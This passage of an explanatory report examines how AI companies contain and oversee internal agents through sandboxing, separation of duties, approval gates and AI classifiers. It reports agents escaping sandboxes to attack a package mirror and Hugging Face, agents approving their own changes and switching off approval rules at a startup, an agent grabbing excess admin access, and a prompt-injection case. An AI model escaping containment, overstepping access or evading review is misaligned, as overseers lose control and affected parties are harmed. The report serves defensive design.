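The hacking tests are good evidence about the barriers, because a package mirror has the same flaws whoever uses it, and a company's ordinary engineering agents need packages too. The tests are much weaker evidence about how often an agent doing ordinary work would attack a barrier, because they reward breaking into things and OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

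In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. If that reduction applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would still have joined. Those seven might never have found one another, but OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to a single agent.

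The behavior began during ordinary tasks, not hacking tasks. The first agent to attack the mirror in May was trying to complete a spreadsheet and could not reach the links it needed. Another was looking for a missing protein file and left the first note asking other agents for it. Broken links and missing files are common in any office, and Anthropic also observes that agents often look for workarounds when they cannot complete a task.

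### What the companies changed

On July 20 OpenAI required virtual machines for everything in the affected research environment and, for a time, blocked all outgoing connections. It later removed the package mirror from that environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, made stronger isolation a general requirement for any workload that runs code written by a model. The rule also covers software that an agent could take over through its output, such as a program that grades the agent's answers. Workloads involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, had to meet the strictest version, and many stayed paused until they did.

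OpenAI now also has one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster, so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet even indirectly, though some may use a cached internet service if their work requires it. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits.

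Isolation failed again in September, soon after these measures were in place. A model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Almost every networked machine uses DNS, so it is easy to overlook as a way out. This time, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

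OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September case is stronger evidence because nobody had studied it in advance.

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. It said it was still working toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should have models from current training runs attack the sandbox, the perimeter around it and every service that a model could touch, including internet caches. Such tests would have covered the package mirror. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning,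 the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and not to agents that employees use at work.

By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continuously try to escape the research environment or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

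Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, before any of the disclosures. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. After July, Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and deployed a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to an external compromise.

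Rules now also apply to partners that test Anthropic's models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that each task is solvable. In prompts, the partner should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access, because that may be false.

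The commitments are looser for agents in everyday internal use. Anthropic says it applies "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" to the most autonomous of them. Auto-mode classifiers are models that judge an agent's actions so that a user doesn't have to approve them. Even a highly autonomous agent may therefore work without a sandbox, and Anthropic doesn't commit to either safeguard for less autonomous agents. In November, OpenAI said that it relies heavily on sandboxing in research, and that alignment and other system-level controls matter more as models gain broader access in deployment. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

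Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Claude could not have diagnosed Anthropic's crashing training jobs from inside a sealed sandbox. A company could still keep such an agent off the internet and away from unrelated systems, but no sandbox can protect the cluster from an agent whose job is to change it.

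## Dividing duties so that no agent completes a sensitive change alone

Even when an agent's job is to change a system, a company can give it only part of the process. For example, the agent that repairs the evaluation script can be allowed to write the fix but not deploy it.

### One code change, from proposal to release

The repair goes through six steps. The agent proposes a change, called a pull request. Automated tests run on it. A reviewer reads it and approves or rejects it. Someone merges it into the official code. A build system turns the code into a working program, and someone releases it to the machines that will run it.

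Some of these steps can safely share an identity. The pairs below should not.

| Never the same identity | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Proposing the change and approving it | A mistake or a planted fault gets no second look |
| Proposing the change and controlling the tests it must pass | The author relaxes a test until the fault passes |
| Proposing the change and building the program | The program contains code that no reviewer saw |
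| Building the program and releasing it | Nobody compares the released program with the approved code |
| Any of these steps and administering the approval rule | Someone suspends the rule for one change, then restores it |

Authors normally write tests for their own fixes, and they should, but they should not control which tests a change must pass before it is accepted.

The table omits merging because merging involves no decision if the software blocks every change that lacks an approval. Even the author's agent can then carry out the merge. Vendors disagree about this. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools. GitHub bars its Copilot agent from merging its own pull request. Cursor's documentation describes an agent that evaluates a change and records an approval itself if the risk is below a threshold that a person set earlier.

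An approval also has to apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw, or the author could get a harmless change approved and then add to it. *L3M* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, identifies that version by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In its example, one agent builds a program but can't run it. A second agent receives the program by its digest and can run it but not alter it. This pattern is optional in L3M, but the design does enforce a related rule that an agent may grant permissions to agents it starts and never to itself.

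### A review that one person could skip

Twice in 2025, xAI blamed problems with its chatbot, Grok, on unreviewed changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In February, someone added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Users could read the prompt and pointed out the new line, and xAI reversed the change.

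On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, another change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. This time xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. VentureBeat noted that the company did not say who had done it or how. xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

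Of these fixes, only the added checks separate duties. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change once it is live, as users did in February. If xAI's account is right, whoever changed the prompt in May could put the change into effect without an approver, so review was optional in practice. An internal agent with the same access could cause the same trouble by following a careless instruction. The rules for code should also cover prompts, since in this case a few lines of text changed the behavior of a public product.

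### Static and dynamic separation

Some duties should never be assigned to the same identity, regardless of the item involved. For instance, someone who administers the approval rule should not also run agents whose work the rule governs. This is called static separation, and a company can check it by comparing the lists of who holds each duty.

Static separation would be very wasteful if applied to everything. A team of ten engineers would have to split into people who only write code and people who only review it. Dynamic separation lets everyone do both, but bars a person or agent from a role on an item because of what they have already done on it. An engineer who wrote one change can review the next, but if she adds a correction while reviewing, she becomes an author and someone else has to approve the result. The system therefore needs a reliable history of each item.

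Both forms are older than AI agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by D. R. Kuhn on mutually exclusive roles and a 1999 paper by Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri on rules about who may perform which task in a workflow, and in what order.

### Who counts as someone else

For an item *x*, the basic rule is

author(*x*) ≠ approver(*x*).

*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, uses this rule in its stricter mode. Nobody, however senior, may publish a version they wrote. The check runs in the interface that every change must pass through, so a faulty or malicious program on a user's machine can't bypass it.

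Because a company can create a new identity for every task, agents can easily satisfy this rule without achieving its purpose. Suppose one of an engineer's agents writes a repair and another approves it. The two agents have different identities, but the engineer is the only person who has had any say. The rule therefore has to compare the people who control the agents.

For any party *p*, let *S*(*p*) be a set that contains *p*. If *p* is an agent, the set also contains its operator (the person it works for), every agent above it in the chain of delegation, and its model. An approval counts only if

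*S*(author(*x*)) ∩ *S*(approver(*x*)) = ∅,

that is, if the two sets have nothing in common. If several parties have changed *x*, this must hold for each of them. Here is how the rule works for two engineers, Ann and Ben:

| Author | Approver | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent | Ann | No, she is its operator |
| Ann's agent | Another of Ann's agents | No, they share an operator |
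| An agent started by a planning agent | The planning agent | No, it is the author's parent |
| Ann's agent | Ben's agent, running on the same model | No, they share a model |
| Ann's agent | Ben | Yes |

The fourth row is the most debatable, and a company that accepts copies of one model as separate parties would drop the model from the set.

GitHub already applies the first row to its own coding agent by barring the person who requested the work from supplying the required approval. To apply the rule more widely, a system has to record who started each agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes an authorization model that does this. In its example, a developer named Alice lets a planning agent act for her under a time condition, and separate delegations allow one agent to view documents and another to write to the code repository.

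*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows what happens without such records. It studies Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is the technical lead. No agent there had its own GitHub account, so each used an engineer's. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding routine updates by a bot. Every change had passed its required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and 57 of those 71 changes themselves carried markers of agent work.

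Manji had personally decided some of these approvals and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The study therefore can't establish how many of the 71 changes a second person had judged. An auditor couldn't either, because the records would show 71 approvals by the technical lead. The problem extends beyond this startup. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Hassan (2026) followed agents' pull requests from start to finish and found that agents rarely have the authority to merge. Where they do, the logs show who carried out the merge, but not who decided on it.

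Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, but on GitHub separate identities aren't enough, because the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit reviews. The approval rule has to count only approvals from a list of people, and agents must not be able to edit the rule or the list.

### A training run

The most sensitive decisions in a training run are which data to use and which reward, the score that determines which behavior training reinforces. A mistake in either can be much harder to find than a bug in a program, because its effects are spread across the model's weights. Someone also has to launch the run, evaluate the resulting model and manage the system that monitors the agents involved.

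| Never the same identity | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Setting the data or reward and authorizing the launch | A bad reward shapes the model before anyone else has examined it |
| Setting the data or reward and evaluating the result | Training targets the test, and the scores mean little |
| Launching the run and evaluating the result | The launcher tests many versions and reports the most flattering one |
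| Any of these duties and administering the monitor | Someone hides what they did in the other role |

Static separation suits the last row. The company should keep the monitor's administrators, and any agents they use, out of training altogether. In July 2026, agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure read secrets belonging to its security monitoring tool, so the danger is plausible. Dynamic separation is enough for the other rows. An agent that set the reward for one model can evaluate a second model, provided it had no part in training the second.

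Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, recommend that a company establish and maintain its safety tests, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system it is evaluating. Taken literally, this would still let a current model write both the training data and the tests for its successor, since the successor is a different system. But if the current model has a blind spot, it could pass it on through the data and also fail to test for it. A cautious company would therefore not let the older model do both jobs.

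The approval gate for a training run also has to be at the launch, rather than at the merge as it is for ordinary software. Carlucci and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic that research code reaches its primary codebase less consistently than infrastructure code does. A researcher's agent could therefore start a run from code that was never merged. The approval has to specify the exact code, data and reward. Long runs often change midway, for instance when someone adjusts the data mix, and each such change needs a new approval.

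### What a review of separate permissions misses

Parisel argues that a company would miss two kinds of danger if it checked all of this by asking whether each agent, taken alone, has too much access.

One is gatekeeping, in which an agent that cannot read model weights can approve other agents' requests to read them. A list of its permissions would show no access to weights, even though it can decide who gets access. The other is composition, in which permissions that are harmless on their own form a harmful chain. Suppose one agent summarizes test results, a second reads the summaries and marks models as ready, and a third releases any model marked ready. None of them can both judge a model and release it, but a false summary from the first could lead the others to release a dangerous model to customers.

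Parisel's method for finding such cases starts with a map of influence between agents. An arrow runs from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write to something *V* reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map manageable, it shows only links between agents whose permissions lie far enough apart in the company. The distance between two different resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

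where *D* is the depth in the organization chart of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole company as 0, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for the more sensitive of the two. In the paper's invented company, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. For highly sensitive resources in those two departments, *F* is 1.75, so *d* is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The example sets the threshold for drawing an arrow at exactly this value.

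The method then looks for pairs in which one agent can approve the other's access and a path of arrows connects them in either direction. It also flags connected agents whose combined reach covers parts of the company that must stay separate under its policy. In one of the paper's cases, one agent submits evidence supporting a release, and another reads the evidence and decides. Each has a reach of about 0.22, well within the example's limit of 0.5 for any single agent. The pair still fails because the agent asking for the release also supplies the evidence the approver relies on.

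Parisel proves two things about this model. First, the distance *d*(*a*, *c*) is never greater than the larger of *d*(*a*, *b*) and *d*(*b*, *c*), provided that the largest sensitivity multiplier is less than four times the smallest. This condition ensures that a level in the organization chart always outweighs a difference in sensitivity. Second, lowering the threshold or adding agents to a group never makes a finding of this kind disappear.

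Neither proof shows that a flagged pair could do harm or that an unflagged pair is safe. The method depends on a correct list of which approvals unlock which resources. It also doesn't represent time, so it can't express dynamic separation. At an AI company, the agents that train a model and those that evaluate it may all belong to one research department, where distances are small, so the threshold could leave the most important link off the map. Setting the threshold to zero would restore that link and, by the second proof, lose no finding, but security staff would have many more links to examine.

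### How divided duties wear away

Carlucci and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and independent research, studied what happens to controls in use. They modeled a generic AI developer with internal coding agents, based on current law and public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This developer has fairly good controls. People normally review agents' code before it is merged, monitors read the agents' sessions, and access to the most sensitive assets requires more than one party.

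They applied three methods from systems-safety engineering, which grew out of fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether the published description of a system gives every duty an owner and a source of feedback. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a command, such as stopping an agent, could come too late, at the wrong moment or not at all. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause a failure even when nothing has broken.

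The public documents named no owner for four duties:

- keeping the policy on models' access to sensitive resources up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI developers, requires risk assessments and incident reports. The companies may well have assigned all four duties internally. But if the documents name neither the person who widens an agent's access nor the person who runs that agent, an outsider can't tell whether they are the same person. The paper also reports that a named officer can put a model into use before an audit is complete, while nobody has the matching power to withdraw it. That finding is less convincing, since the paper's own table shows that the same officer can restrict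 deployment.

Its analysis of code review is more worrying. A reviewer usually gets the agent's explanation with the code and reads it first or alongside. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent said, and may never form a separate view of what it does. Carlucci and colleagues say that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is susceptible to this. The problem is much like Parisel's case of the agent that supplies the evidence for its own request, because the approver is separate from the author but still starts from the author's account.

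Tests can lose their independence gradually. As agents add code, tests and documentation, later agents use this material as a guide, and reviewers use it to judge what looks normal. A systematic error in the model can then end up in the tests that should catch it. For safety evaluations, the paper proposes that the company set aside any material influenced by the model being evaluated until someone rebuilds it from independent sources. Doing this for every test would be hard at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code.

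Exceptions also accumulate. A team grants an agent extra access for an urgent job and forgets to remove it. Another team deletes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes doubles. Each decision may be sensible, but teams make all of them under the same pressure to work faster, so several controls can weaken at once. The paper suggests that companies track the number and age of their exceptions, and compare the volume of agents' changes with the time reviewers have.

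Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions, did not observe any company, and did not estimate how likely each failure is. They used a language model to draft about 250 accident scenarios and another instance to group them, then checked the output by hand. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it offers little insight into an agent that is trying to defeat the controls.

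Bashi AI's records show such exceptions. Over three days from September 29, mostly during an emergency security repair, agents using Manji's account repeatedly suspended the approval rule, each time for a single merge, and then restored it. In the week the rule took effect, 17 changes reached the main code or production in breach of it. The team later approved all but four of them. The rule has stayed on since October 3, but when the study ended, the account the agents used still had permission to switch it off.

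## Human approval of sensitive actions

A rule requiring a second person to approve a change works only if software blocks the change until that person approves it. An approval gate is the point where software holds an agent's action until an authorized approver allows or refuses it. Code review is the most familiar example, but a company can also use approval gates for training runs, data transfers and changes to access rights.

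### How an approval gate works

Suppose an agent has prepared a large training run and asks to start it. The gate works as follows:

1. The policy engine, which checks each of the agent's actions, classifies the launch as one that needs approval.
2. The gate holds the launch. If nobody answers in time, the gate refuses it.
3. The gate shows the approver the exact code, data, reward and number of chips, along with the effects, such as which other jobs will have to wait.
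4. The approver proves their identity in a way that no agent can copy, for example by touching a physical security key.
5. The gate computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the request, and ties the approval to it.
6. The gate sets an expiry time, perhaps an hour away, and allows the approval to be used once.
7. Just before the launch, the gate computes the hash again. It starts the run only if the two hashes match and the approval is unused and still valid.
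8. The gate records the request, what the approver saw, the decision and the result.

The security key matters because a login alone may not show that a person made the decision. At Bashi AI, for example, agents submitted approvals through an engineer's account.

The hash can cover

*h* = *H*(action, settings, contents of every file involved, destination, agent),

where *H* is a function whose output changes if any part of the input does. It has to cover the contents of the files because an agent could rewrite a file after the approval and keep the name.

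Even an exact description of an action can mislead the person approving it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text injected through a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user allows emails to the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the report contains the raw rows.

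One proposed remedy is a gate that keeps its own record of which files came from which and ignores the agent's account of its work. The gate shows the approver the user's original restriction alongside a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." If the record has a gap, the gate reports the action's effect as unknown, and the tested version blocks the action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. A gate should therefore count refusals and bring in a person when they accumulate.

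### Emergency access

If a faulty job is deleting training data while the only approver is asleep, waiting for approval may do more harm than acting without it. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets a named person on call skip the approval, but that person is held accountable afterward. Hospitals use it to let doctors open the records of unconscious patients who aren't assigned to them.

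A person who needs emergency access first gives a reason. The system then grants only the access that the emergency requires, alerts colleagues at once, and records every command in a log that the person can't edit. The access expires automatically after a short time. Within a fixed period, perhaps one working day, someone who wasn't involved decides whether there was an emergency, whether each action was necessary and whether the changes can stay. If staff need emergency access every week, the normal approval process is probably too slow or has too few approvers.

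An agent may ask for emergency access, but only a person should be able to grant it, because an agent trying to get around an obstacle could easily treat a blocked task as an emergency. Stopping an agent should never need approval, since requiring approval would only have lengthened the delay at OpenAI in July.

Switching off the approval rule for a single merge, as agents did at Bashi AI, is a poor way to make an exception. The rule is off for everyone until it is restored, and the log records the settings change but not the reason for it.

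### Which actions need approval

A company can sort actions by reversibility, reach and sensitivity. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and at what cost. Reach is how many systems and people it affects, and sensitivity is how much harm could come from exposing or altering the asset. An AI company might sort some common actions like this:

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Sensitivity | Gate |
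|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a working copy of code | Complete | One folder | Low | None |
| Launching a large training run | Staff can stop it, but the computing time is gone | Much of a cluster | High, since data and reward shape the model | Someone who chose neither the data nor the reward |
| Changing a monitor | Staff can restore the setting, but can't recover activity it failed to record | Every agent it watches | High | Someone outside the teams whose agents it watches |
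| Exporting data | None once a copy is outside | Anyone who obtains the copy | Depends on the data | The data's owner, who sees the contents and the destination |
| Granting access | Staff can revoke it, but not undo its use | Everything the access opens | That of the most sensitive item it opens | The resource's owner, with an end date |

No single column determines whether an action needs human approval. A message to a colleague is irreversible but seldom important enough to need it. Changes to the monitor should require approval even though they are easy to reverse, because they could hide other actions.

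*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a simple version of this sorting on a platform for scientific computing. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need confirmation to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions. Submitting a workflow always needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

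Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions in much the same way in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, partly because version control keeps the old copies. Most other actions go to the auto-mode classifier. Its rules target destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

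Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company of actions that the classifier stopped. In one session, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

Commands are hard to sort by name because the name may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Sorting by consequence takes judgment, and software makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 tools, many of them deliberately difficult, by what they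 could do. In simulations of a ban on each kind of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. When Yan ran ten of the difficult tools through the model ten times each, the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

### What approvers catch

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, and an approver who has it may approve a request before reading it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, so an approver may trust the agent even after reading the whole request.

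Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count by Anthropic and 97% in its August 2026 count. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts, because if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect approver accepts 99.99% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve reflexively.

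Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported at the same time. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who approve prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

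The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so engineers protecting a live system would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote and reports that its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers did so badly that it would be unwise to assume trained staff catch nearly everything.

Users also rely on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users gradually adjusting their settings.

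Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of Claude's turns to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed. Even if that's right, interrupting Claude can't bring back data that has already left the company.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company therefore shouldn't widen an agent's permissions just because someone has approved its last hundred requests.

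Studies of code review have more mixed results, because reviewers have more time and see more of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company with a mandate to double its output using AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet after the mandate, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people.

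People who review AI-written code do seem to engage with it, but much of the code gets no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. Maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment.

It is harder to tell how much damage this does. At the company with the mandate, pull requests grew 1.8-fold while changes that developers later reversed grew 1.4-fold, so there was no sign of a surge in bad code. But developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that reviewers often missed recurring security weaknesses in AI-written patches while rejecting other changes for minor issues.

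### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose agents at a company make 10,000 requests a day, one of which is harmful, and a human approver stops 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. On average, the approver stops 0.9 harmful requests a day and about 200 harmless ones (0.02 × 9,999), so about one stop in 223 is correct.

In general, the number of harmless stops for each harmful one is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*),

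where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests the approver catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests the approver stops. When *p* is tiny, even a careful approver produces mostly false alarms. The approver may then learn to expect them and begin to wave requests through, which lowers *c*.

Asking less often helps if it raises *p*. In February, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. Internal agents may differ, but at that rate, a gate for irreversible actions alone would receive 80 of the 10,000 requests. The table shows what the same approver would achieve:

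| Requests sent to the approver | Harmful stops per day | Harmless stops per day | Harmless stops for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.9 | 200 | 222 |
| 80, always including the harmful one | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 80, including the harmful one four days in five | 0.72 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 80 at random | 0.007 | 1.6 | 222 |

The last row shows that cutting the number of prompts achieves nothing unless the sorting is good. In the third row, the company accepts that one harmful action in five will run without anyone being asked. That could still be a good trade if the approver pays more attention to a short list. Sorting catches more in total whenever

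(1 − *m*) × *c*(few) > *c*(many),

where *m* is the share of harmful actions that the sorting misses, and the two values of *c* are the approver's catch rates with few and many prompts. Using the 17% and 5% from Anthropic's experiment, *m* could be as high as 70%. This is mostly a measure of how little a tired approver catches, and no company should want sorting that poor. The same experiment suggests dividing the 80 requests among several people, so that nobody reaches 50 in a session.

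Showing people fewer approval prompts may not make them stricter. In Yan's main study, which was preregistered, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model first removed eight harmless requests, people blocked 53.9%, even though the seven made up a larger share of the requests they saw.

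A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already dealt with the worst of it. The overreach was fairly mild, such as a call to confirm a flight or a $12 insurance policy, and 18 prompts are too few to tire most people. Both limitations make the study weak evidence about fatigue at an AI company.

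### Whether a person should approve every consequential step

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that some decisions, such as making a large, irreversible payment, are too important to leave to an agent if there is even a small chance of error. Approval also leaves a person answerable for the action, and that person may know something missing from the agent's rules, such as a customer's deadline that day.

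*The End of Code Review* (2026), however, argues that routine approval becomes a formality: people approve agents' code because it looks correct and passes its tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that a separate agent review the code, and that people step in only when the agents are uncertain or the risk passes a set threshold. Anthropic's experiment supports this view for approval of single commands. The code review studies support it less well, because reviewers in them spent more effort on AI-written changes.

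Both sides want a person to decide the riskiest cases, so they disagree less than they seem to. Claude Code runs in auto mode by default for Anthropic's own staff, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The two sides disagree about where to set the threshold for human review and whether small steps below it can add up to something that should be reviewed. The invoice example shows that small steps can add up this way. Asking a person about every step wouldn't solve this if each prompt described only the current step.

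Giving the approver more information is the proposed remedy with the best evidence. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
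| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. After statistical adjustment, arranging them better cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, approvers let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement. The volunteers also had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who sees one harmful request in 10,000.

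Better approval prompts depend on software that finds the relevant facts. In a separate test, the monitor behind this interface detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), and an approver would have had no warning of the other 13. A clear summary can also make people too confident. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a display helped people find agents' errors faster but increased their false confidence.

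Asking people to approve a plan before the work starts is promising. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they appear to read plans more closely, though many may just prefer another approach. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans give approvers much more information than the one-line raw commands that most products show. A company would still need to require approval at the launch of a training run, because the agent could depart from the plan.

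Using AI in review doesn't necessarily reduce the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI reviewers with how difficult they found the volume of reviews. It found no support for the claim that AI review removes that difficulty.

Other proposals are still untested. Shavit and colleagues suggest that minimum review times could prevent rubber-stamping, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from a mistake. A forced wait might make approvers read the request, or they might do something else until they can approve it. A company could find out by using Anthropic's method on its own approvers, occasionally showing them a dangerous request that can't run and recording how many refuse it.

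## Approval by other AI models

Agents at AI companies make far more requests than people can read, so most requests will go unreviewed unless a model reviews them. A model can judge a request within seconds, and its reviews don't become less careful over time. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto-mode classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on.

Frequent prompts also lead people to avoid the checks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had let Codex, the company's coding agent, run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do.

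The approving model can be a second instance of the model that did the work, a different model from the same developer, or another developer's model. A company can also ask a panel of models and send any cases where they disagree to a person. The value of each arrangement depends mainly on how often the models miss the same harmful action.

### Automatic approval in two coding agents

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and answers yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and may overturn the block. Anthropic published these results for a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

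| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

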